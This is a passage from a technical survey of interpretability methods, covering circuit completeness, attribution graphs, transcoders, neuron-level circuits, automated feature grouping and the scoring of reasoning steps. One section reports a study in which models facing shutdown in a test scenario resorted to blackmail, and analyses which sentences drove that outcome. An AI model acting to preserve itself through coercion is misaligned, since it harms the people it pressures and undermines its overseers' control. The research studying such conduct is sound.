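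A faithful circuit may still leave out part of the mechanism. One definition of completeness asks whether the circuit C and the full model M respond alike when the researcher removes the same components K from both:

incompleteness(K) = |Y(C without K) − Y(M without K)|.

Suppose removing the main heads lowers the full model's margin from 3 to 2.5, because other heads take over, but lowers the circuit's margin to 0.5. The incompleteness is the difference between these margins, 2, and the circuit evidently lacks those other heads. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a simpler check in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They run only the edges outside the circuit, and if those can still do the task, the circuit is incomplete.

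The completeness score of an attribution graph is the average share of the nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes. Researchers calculate it from edge weights without any intervention. A graph could score 0.95 and still omit a backup component that was inactive on the prompt.

Even a circuit that passes these tests may reveal little about a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also examines whether a circuit is consistent (similar across examples of one task) and specific (different from the circuits for unrelated tasks). Circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers consisted largely of the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific, but varied from one example to the next.

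### How well attribution graphs predict interventions

The features of a cross-layer transcoder complicate interventions because each can write to many layers. Adding a feature's vectors at every layer could count its effect twice, since the change at layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 computes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Choose a range of layers.
2. Start from the activations recorded in the original run, and calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the feature had a different activation.
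3. Run the model with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values, and with all attention weights fixed at their recorded values.
4. Let the MLP layers after the range respond, and record the changes in later features and in the output.

No MLP layer within the range can react to the intervention, so the experiment nearly repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge weight. A direct edge from feature A to feature B is therefore almost certain to pass. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the knock-on effects as the real test. For example, if the graph has a path from A through B to C, suppressing A should also reduce C. Because the attention weights are fixed, the test also can't detect an influence that works by changing where a head attends.

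To measure overall agreement, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph and no effect in the model, or the reverse. These results are good evidence that the graph identifies which features influence which, but they probably overstate how well it predicts effects on later features, because some pairs were almost certain to agree. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph gets the sign of each influence right.

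They also made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if the replacement model's effect has the ideal length, so most of the error at that layer comes from direction.

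The agreement weakens over further layers, so a long path through a graph deserves less confidence than a single edge. The direction of the predicted change drifts gradually, while its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the normalisation divisors constant. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better.

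The case studies look more successful than these averages, partly because of how the researchers ran them. They changed whole groups of features at once, often setting them to negative values that the features never take on their own. For each group, they also used the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. There is a legitimate reason to vary the range, because one that extends past the next features on the path blocks the effect being tested. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and later, so their effect should shrink as the range extends beyond that layer.

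Choosing the largest effect makes the graph look better than it is. If interventions on five ranges reduce the output by 5, 10, 40, 15 and 5 percent, the chosen result is 40 percent, although the average is 15 percent. Some of the difference may be chance, and the choice hides the ranges where the prediction failed. A fairer test would fix the range in advance, or choose it the same way for a control group of random features.

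Some case studies also test whether edges missing from the graph are really absent. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has separate paths from the "sport" features and the "Michael Jordan" features. As expected from the graph, suppressing either group greatly weakened "basketball" and affected the other group much less. Exact outputs are harder to predict. On "36+59=", suppressing Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added final digits of 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

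### The same output by a different mechanism

Nothing in a transcoder's training requires it to use the same method as the MLP layer it imitates. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random lists recovers almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5 percent of the training data copies of a single list p, which begins 1, 1, 1 and continues with zeros. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs all of it at once:

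p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

The original layer has no such unit. But handling p in the original way takes three active features, while the new feature handles it alone and so incurs a lower sparsity penalty. The transcoder memorises more as p appears more often and as the penalty gets stronger.

The two mechanisms give the same output on p but respond differently to small changes in it. If λ = 1 and b = 2, lowering the first number from 1 to 0.9 makes the original layer output 0.9, 1, 1, while the memorised feature outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. Olah therefore added a training penalty for any mismatch in how the outputs respond to small changes in the input (their Jacobians). This removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and thinks transcoders for real models shouldn't match these responses perfectly, because superposition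 blurs them.

The errors of a cross-layer transcoder can be more serious for a reasoning graph, because it can remove a whole step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network built by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer tests the two pairs and the second combines the results. The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without any active features in the second. Its first-layer features recognised combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so the two-step calculation became a sum of one-step ones. In the original network, disabling the second layer's neuron destroys the answer, but the graph has no node there. A per-layer transcoder preserved both steps.

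The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Four vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of √4 = 2 if they belong to one feature, but a total length of 4 if they belong to four separate features. The penalty is therefore smaller when an already active early feature writes to later layers than when new features become active there.

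This is harder to show in language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. The same researchers compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B reciting a software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The general features were also active on other texts, and suppressing them changed the verb form the model predicted. This supports the per-layer graph but isn't conclusive. The absence of the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features from the cross-layer graph is similar evidence.

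A reader of the researchers' online post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers welcomed the test but disagreed with this view of unfaithfulness, because two multiplication procedures can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still work differently, and the graph is supposed to show which one the model uses. The researchers also proposed penalising each decoder vector separately. Another reader had tried this on Qwen 3 models and seen little change in how active features were spread across layers.

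Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text to match every layer's output, not only the final one, will limit such differences, but they don't claim that this rules them out. A short path in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped an intermediate step.

### Components that hide an ablation

An ablation can also miss a real edge if other components compensate for the loss. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads are largely responsible for copying the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the margin changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight backup heads, known from earlier work, compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

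Testing components one at a time can't reveal such a backup. Suppose a backup contributes nothing while the main head works, and 2 when the main head is gone. Removing the backup from the intact model has no effect, exactly as if it were irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head twice:

score(u) = effect of removing u after the main heads − effect of removing u from the intact model.

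The backup scores 2 and an irrelevant head scores 0. In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage their removal does. Adding the highest-scoring heads to the circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method works only if the researcher already knows which main components to remove.

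*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether these heads are dormant. It describes some of them as counterweights, which oppose the main heads even in the intact model. Removing the main heads leaves the counterweights with less to oppose, so they push down less on the right name. This looks like repair, although nothing new has switched on. All seven heads that followed the paper's proposed law on the IOI task were counterweights. If this account is right, the graph of the intact model should include the counterweights with negative edges, whereas a dormant backup would be absent from it.

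### Different graphs that pass the same tests

More than one graph might pass all the tests described so far. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine a single set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced the output perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a system of logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

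Even stricter tests based on interventions can accept more than one explanation of the same network. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A placement passed if swapping in values from other inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Language models are much larger and trained on far more tasks, so it isn't obvious how the result carries over to them.

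Chen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. They searched for one circuit for the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the edges outside the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so both circuits pass the completeness check. Yet they share only 96 edges, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several largely separate mechanisms for the task, which work in normal operation and not just as backups after damage. Their evidence is less direct than it seems, because they set all other edges to zero and optimised the remaining ones to do the task. The search may therefore have found circuits that can do the task but that the intact model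 doesn't rely on. Accuracy also requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, by any margin.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons selected for each two-step question, which avoids the need for an optimised search. A few neurons were often enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group did so, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, but it makes sense that many different small interventions can change an answer the model preferred only narrowly.

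Two circuits with different edges may also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied how common the words in the prompts were. Automated methods found circuits that differed in structure but implemented the same computation. Such differences matter little to someone who wants to know which intermediate results the model used.

Only one of the two readings of the Boolean network has an intermediate step, and that difference matters. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control a model. If the purpose is to establish how the model reached an answer, researchers need an experiment whose result would depend on which graph is correct. Disabling the second layer's neuron is such an experiment for the Boolean network, but a researcher who tested only the edges in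 the cross-layer graph would have no reason to try it.

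## A worked extraction on a two-step factual question

Researchers have extracted graphs for the Dallas question from several models, using learned features as nodes in some graphs and plain neurons in others. The question is an easy case because everyone agrees what the intermediate result should be, so it's easier to see where an extraction goes wrong.

### The graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues started from a pruned attribution graph for their Dallas prompt. Many of its features had related meanings and played similar parts, so the researchers merged them by hand into groups, which they call supernodes. Some groups represent a thing, such as Dallas or Texas. Others promote an output: "say a capital" features, for example, raise the scores of capital cities as the next word. In simplified form, the graph looks like this:

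```
Dallas  --->  Texas  ------------->  say Austin  --->  Austin
   |                                   ^    ^
   +----------- shortcut --------------+    |

|
capital  --->  say a capital  --------------+
```

The graph has two paths from Dallas to the answer, one through Texas and one direct. The answer also depends on the capital branch, because it takes both "Texas" and "say a capital" to determine which city to name.

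Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. The two branches therefore seem mostly independent, as drawn in the graph. But these results don't distinguish between the two routes that start at Dallas, because inhibiting Dallas cuts off both.

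Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento". The researchers took the California features from a graph of the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". That graph had the same structure, with California as the intermediate step. During the swap, the prompt still contained "Dallas" and the shortcut was still available, so the intermediate features can override the shortcut. The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributes in a normal run, because the researchers could choose how strongly to activate the new features. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked but required stronger activation, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

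Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes, so most prompts probably don't yield such a clear graph.

### The same question in the neurons of Llama 3.1

Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the extraction on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and started the model's reply with "Answer:". Each node in their graph is a single neuron, so they didn't need a transcoder.

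It matters a great deal where one reads the neurons. In Llama, an MLP layer with input x computes

h = SiLU(W(gate) x) ⊙ W(up) x

m = W(down) h.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. The down-projection, W(down), then mixes all the neuron activations into the output m, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used the entries of m, but Arora and colleagues use those of h. The layer's nonlinear step acts on each entry of h separately, which may encourage training to line up meanings with individual entries, and no comparable step treats the entries of m separately.

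To score the neurons, they use relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari (2025), in *RelP*, developed at about the same time. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient, as attribution patching does, but takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant, as in LRP, along with the factor σ(z) in each SiLU.
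3. Halve the gradient where the two remaining factors of an MLP layer multiply.
4. Run one backward pass from the output, and score each neuron v as

score(v) = a(v) · ∂Y/∂a(v),

where a(v) is the neuron's activation and Y is the quantity to explain. For the Dallas question, Y is the sum of the five highest logits. If there is a counterfactual prompt, the difference between the two activations replaces a(v).

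The halving prevents double counting. With σ held constant, a neuron's activation is the product of a constant s and two numbers, g and u, that each depend linearly on the layer's input. If s = 0.5, g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 3. Multiplying g by its gradient gives 2 × 1.5 = 3, and multiplying u by its gradient gives 3 × 1 = 3, for a total of 6. Halving both products brings the total back to 3. Without the halving, the relevance along a path would double at every MLP layer it passed through.

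The calculation for edges is the same, except that the later neuron's activation replaces Y. Arora and colleagues block the gradient at any MLP layers in between, so an edge measures only the direct effect.

RelP can be far more accurate than ordinary attribution patching. On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", Rezaei Jafari compared both methods with actual patching of the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. The correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods need only two forward passes and one backward pass.

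### How few neurons are enough

Arora and colleagues first tested their approach on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested the selection on 40 new pairs. They measured faithfulness by mean ablation of all neurons outside the circuit. For completeness, they ablated the circuit itself instead:

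completeness = [Y(without circuit) − Y(all averaged)] / [Y(original) − Y(all averaged)].

Here Y is the margin between the two verb forms. A perfect circuit scores 0 under this definition, whereas the best completeness score for an attribution graph is 1.

With integrated gradients as the attribution method, circuits made from the activations h were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the outputs m, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the circuits made from h were about as small as the sparse autoencoder circuits, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

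The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Among the 1,000 top-scoring neurons, it took about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. The comparison also used autoencoders, whereas attribution graphs use transcoders. Subject-verb agreement is a choice between two verb forms in simple template sentences, so the figure of 200 neurons may be a poor guide to how many a question with several steps requires.

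### Steering the Texas neurons

Arora and colleagues first removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset. On the Dallas question, 257 of the remaining neurons each scored at least 0.5 percent of the total being explained. The researchers picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups from Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the model and the type of node are both different. But the researchers knew the earlier graph when they chose the neurons, and their drawing omits the other 234.

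They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state, as the two-step account predicts. Steering the six neurons for the general concept of a state didn't change the top answer, so this test doesn't support that node despite its high attribution. Because the researchers picked one factor per group to report, the successes show that a group can change the answer at a suitable strength, but they don't measure its normal effect.

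One neuron in layer 23 is described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of 50 questions like the Dallas one, scaling this neuron between zero and twice its normal activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the state is available inside the model and that a separate step turns it into a capital.

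### Neurons or learned features

Neurons are part of the original model, so a graph built from them has no error nodes. Researchers can trace neurons at any stage of training without training a new dictionary. The graph also can't include mechanisms that exist only in a transcoder, like the memorised feature in Olah's toy model. The edges are still approximations, and frozen attention limits them too.

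Neurons are harder to name because their activations can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have unrelated meanings. One neuron from the agreement circuits is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so it needs two descriptions.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, compared transcoder features with neurons as graph nodes, using 100 questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B. A language model read descriptions of the nodes and sorted them into groups, leaving out any that didn't fit. It grouped 60.2 percent of the features but only 21.6 percent of the neurons. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, since the neuron graphs had about 148 nodes each and the transcoder graphs about 45. The numbers of grouped nodes were similar (32 neurons and 27 features). Still, some intermediate results appeared only among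 the features. When the question asked for the capital of the state containing Burlington, only the features yielded a Vermont group. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that learned features do better than neurons on narrow concepts.

### How grouping and naming go wrong

Features are grouped partly because of feature splitting, in which a broad feature tends to break up into several narrower ones as the dictionary gets larger. A small dictionary might have one Texas feature where a large one has separate features for Texan cities, Texan politics and the word "Texas". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single Texas feature would influence the output by 0.30. Ten narrow variants with 0.03 each might all fall below the pruning threshold, and the graph would lose its intermediate step. Suppressing only one of the ten would also change the answer very little, which could make Texas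 look irrelevant. Merging the variants solves both problems, provided that they survive pruning and the analyst finds them all.

The analyst also has to decide which neurons belong to which group. The Dallas group in Llama has two neurons, one responding mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Both could just as well belong to the Texas group. Moving them would leave no Dallas node apart from the input token, and the arrow from Dallas to Texas would then describe a different step.

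Different analysts group the same graph differently. For a prompt about the season after spring, human annotators made a general group for seasons and times of year, while Patel and colleagues' language model made a more specific "say summer" group. Only the "say summer" group shows that the graph contains the answer. Grouping features with several meanings also takes judgement. Analysts often keep such a feature in a group because one of its meanings fits the prompt, which is reasonable but makes it easy to find the step they expected.

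Labels usually come from the texts on which a feature or neuron is most active, with the strongest tokens highlighted. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that this draws attention to the wrong tokens. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the activation came from tokens further back, so a label based on the highlighted word and its neighbours can miss what the neuron responds to.

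### Automating the annotation

Annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours. Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. The model first writes a short description of each feature from five example texts and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a larger one with about 585 features.

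Of the 100 questions about capitals, half had a US state as the intermediate result and half had a country other than the US. The pipeline produced a group of features for the intermediate result in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained suitable features that the pipeline had not grouped, and in the third it contained none. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activations raised it, even on questions the model had originally got wrong.

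This is a good result for finding a step that exists, but all 100 questions have an obvious intermediate step, so the test can't show how often the pipeline would produce a group like Texas when the model doesn't use that step. GPT-5 mini also receives the question and the model's top three predictions, so it could guess that Texas belongs in between. Its instructions limit this risk by requiring group names to come from the feature descriptions, but they also require it to preserve intermediate reasoning steps. The pipeline also ignores the edges, layers and token positions, so the groups alone can't establish the order of the steps.

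Patel and colleagues also measured how well the groups hold together. In one test, a language model reads a group's description and picks the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In the other, it picks the five texts out of ten on which the group's features are active. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the results were as follows:

| Groups | Picks the right feature | Picks the right texts |
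|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

A group can score well on these tests by being a coherent category, even if it doesn't correspond to a step in the computation. When Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems, it produced groups such as "digit tokens" and "plus sign". Only 12 of the 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism, although earlier work had found separate pathways for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87 percent on features and 70 percent on texts.

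### Grouping by what a node does

*ADAG* does not use example texts. It groups neurons by which input tokens drove them and which candidate outputs they promoted. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict these input and output measurements from the description. On eight hand-made groups from the Texas circuit, predictions from an expert's descriptions of the inputs had an average correlation of 0.78 with the measurements, compared with 0.77 for the describing model's. For the outputs, the averages were 0.65 for the expert and 0.81 for the model. However, the model made 20 attempts at each description, and the researchers kept the one that scored best on this same measure.

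Arora and colleagues then ran the whole process on the 50 questions about capitals, dividing the neurons into 64 groups. One group was labeled "Dallas Texas". Removing it lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. The group clearly affects the answer, but its label combines the city with the intermediate result, Texas, so the graph can't show an arrow from one to the other. The method may tend to merge steps in this way, since neurons at successive steps of one path can respond to the same input token and promote the same answer.

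In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) instead observe how each feature behaves on a few new prompts. For the Dallas question, these include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting one particular word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting an upcoming word. One feature was active on "is" in the original prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the new prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting "capital".

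In Gemma 2 2B, this method placed 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features in eight groups. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state's question and amplified those for another's, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Texas as the target, this worked for 40 of the 49 other states. Groups made by people for the Texas graph worked for 38, with only 21 features. Random features never worked. Over all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the automated groups succeeded in 72.8 percent of cases, compared with 4.2 percent for equally influential features chosen without regard to meaning. On questions about who painted a picture, the automated groups succeeded in only 18.9 percent of cases, compared with 7.1 percent for the other features.

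Each swap could involve the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and it counted as a success if any of these worked at some strength. The same rule applied to the controls, so the comparison is fair. But amplifying features for Austin may make the model say "Austin" whether or not it normally identifies Texas first. Testing the intermediate step would require swapping only the state features and counting those successes separately.

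## Joining written reasoning steps into a graph by their influence on one another

The graphs of the Dallas question each explain one predicted token, so they don't suit written reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. A step graph, whose nodes are sentences or longer spans of text, is more practical. Its structure depends heavily on how researchers measure one span's influence on another.

### Resampling the rest of the answer

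Bogdan and colleagues worked mainly with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems and picked ten problems that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each, they kept one correct and one incorrect solution. These 20 reasoning traces average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A language model labelled every sentence by its function. About a third of the sentences calculate something, about a fifth recall facts, roughly 15 percent make plans, and roughly another 15 percent express uncertainty or backtrack.

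A simple way to score a sentence is to stop the model just before it and just after it, demand a final answer each time, and compare the answers. Calculations come out as most important on this measure. But a plan gets little credit if the model has to answer before carrying it out. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish:

1. Keep the text before sentence S and have the model continue it 100 times. Each run starts with a new sentence T in place of S.
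2. Keep the text up to and including S, and have the model continue that 100 times.
3. Discard the runs from step 1 in which T means roughly the same as S.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets of runs.

The importance of S is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | T replaces S, T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q).

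Suppose half the runs without S reach the right answer and the other half reach the same wrong one, while 90 percent of the runs with S are right. The importance of S is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. This number doesn't show whether S helped or hurt. It is also noisy for sentences that the context largely determines, because few runs are left after step 3.

On this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty matter more than calculations or recalled facts, as they also did in a second model with 8 billion parameters. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading digit needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal as a check, and the share of runs that end in the correct answer, 19, rises sharply.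 A test that makes the model answer immediately at that point does not detect this effect.

The same runs also give edges between sentences. For a later sentence F,

edge(S → F) = P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | T replaces S, T unlike S).

F counts as appearing if a small embedding model rates some sentence in the run as close enough to it in meaning. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" added 0.32 to the probability of a later decision to go through every step again. Edges can also be negative. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds digit by 0.22.

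### When a removed step comes back

A run that starts without S may still state the same idea a few sentences later, which makes S look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling until the idea no longer reappears. They call the number of attempts needed the sentence's resilience, and they compute importance only from runs in which nothing similar to S appears.

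They applied this to a test scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four models produced 20 traces each that ended in blackmail. With the original measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. With the new one, plans stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome and disappeared after one to four attempts. However, runs in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways, for instance because the model took an entirely different route, so part of the measured effect could come from the route rather than the sentence.

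Some influences are spread across many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and chose traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer portions of each trace into a prompt with no hint. The rate of hinted answers usually climbed gradually, with no jump at a particular sentence. A graph that keeps only the strongest edges could easily miss such an influence.

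### Heads that keep returning to a few sentences

The second measure in *Thought Anchors* uses attention weights. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues average the weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives from sentences at least four positions later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some concentrate it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues find these "receiver heads" using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far larger than the rest.

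Heads with high kurtosis on half the problems also tended to have high kurtosis on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis mostly attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the average for randomly chosen heads was already 0.45. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks of earlier work, and very little to calculations.

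To find out whether these heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them and compared the result with disabling other heads in the same layers:

| Heads disabled, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The model's normal accuracy on these problems was 64.1 percent. The difference in the second row is statistically significant, but producing it took more than a quarter of the model's heads. Showing that the heads matter also would not show that the sentences they attend to matter. A sentence's position affects its score too. Late sentences compete with a larger number of earlier ones for attention, but they are closer, on average, to the sentences that attend to them.

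Receiver heads are attractive because, once a researcher has identified them, scoring a trace takes a single forward pass. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) use them to find influential sentences and delete them from published traces, so that other developers can't easily train a model on the text. They also compared how a DeepSeek model and a smaller Llama model rank the sentences of the same 128 maths traces, each using its own receiver heads. The rankings had a correlation of 0.78 after the small model had been trained on the large one's traces. They conclude that the small model inherits the large one's anchors. But the correlation was already 0.70 before that training, so most of the agreement must come from something else, such as the text itself or the position of each sentence.

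### Masking attention to one sentence

The third measure changes the model's computation but leaves its text alone. Bogdan and colleagues run the model over the finished trace while blocking all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. They then compare the model's prediction for each later token with its prediction in the normal run. The score for the effect of sentence i on sentence j is

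mask(i → j) = average over the tokens t of j of log KL[ predictions for t, normal and masked ].

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose a model writes:

1. I need the state that Dallas is in, then its capital.
2. Dallas is in Texas.
3. The capital of Texas is Austin.
4. So the answer is Austin.

Masking each of the first three sentences in turn fills a matrix, one row per sentence. The entries are average KL divergences, not their logarithms, to make them easier to read.

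| Masked sentence | Effect on 2 | Effect on 3 | Effect on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 2 | – | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.90 |

Keeping every entry above 0.30 turns the matrix into a chain:

```
1  --->  2  --->  3  --->  4
```

A threshold of 0.12 would add an edge from 1 to 3. The matrix doesn't determine which threshold is right. In their case study, Bogdan and colleagues look for local peaks instead. On the base-16 problem, one peak runs from the decision to double-check the first answer (sentence 12) to the conflicting result of 19 bits (sentence 43). Another runs from that result to the question of why the answers differ (sentence 65), and a third runs from sentence 12 to the explanation that leading zeros don't count (sentence 66).

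Averaging the logarithms of the KL values instead of the values themselves can change which sentence appears to have more influence. Suppose masking sentence A changes one token of a five-token sentence a lot (a KL of 4) and the other four hardly at all (0.01 each), while masking sentence B changes all five slightly (0.1 each). A has the larger effect by the plain average (0.81 against 0.10), but B has the larger effect by the average of the logarithms (−2.3 against −3.4). If the one token is "Austin", the plain average is surely the better measure.

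Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, noticed that the *Thought Anchors* paper includes the logarithm but its code leaves it out. In their tests on grade-school maths problems, the version without the logarithm did better for all four models.

They also propose a replacement, AttriCoT, which deletes a piece of the text and records how much less likely the model becomes to write each later piece exactly as it did. It then fits a linear model in which every earlier piece adds a fixed amount to the log probability of a later one:

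log P(piece t) ≈ constant + Σ β(s, t) · [1 if piece s is present, 0 if not].

If the researcher deletes only one piece at a time, β(s, t) is the fall in log probability when s is missing. The linear model becomes useful when some runs delete two pieces at once.

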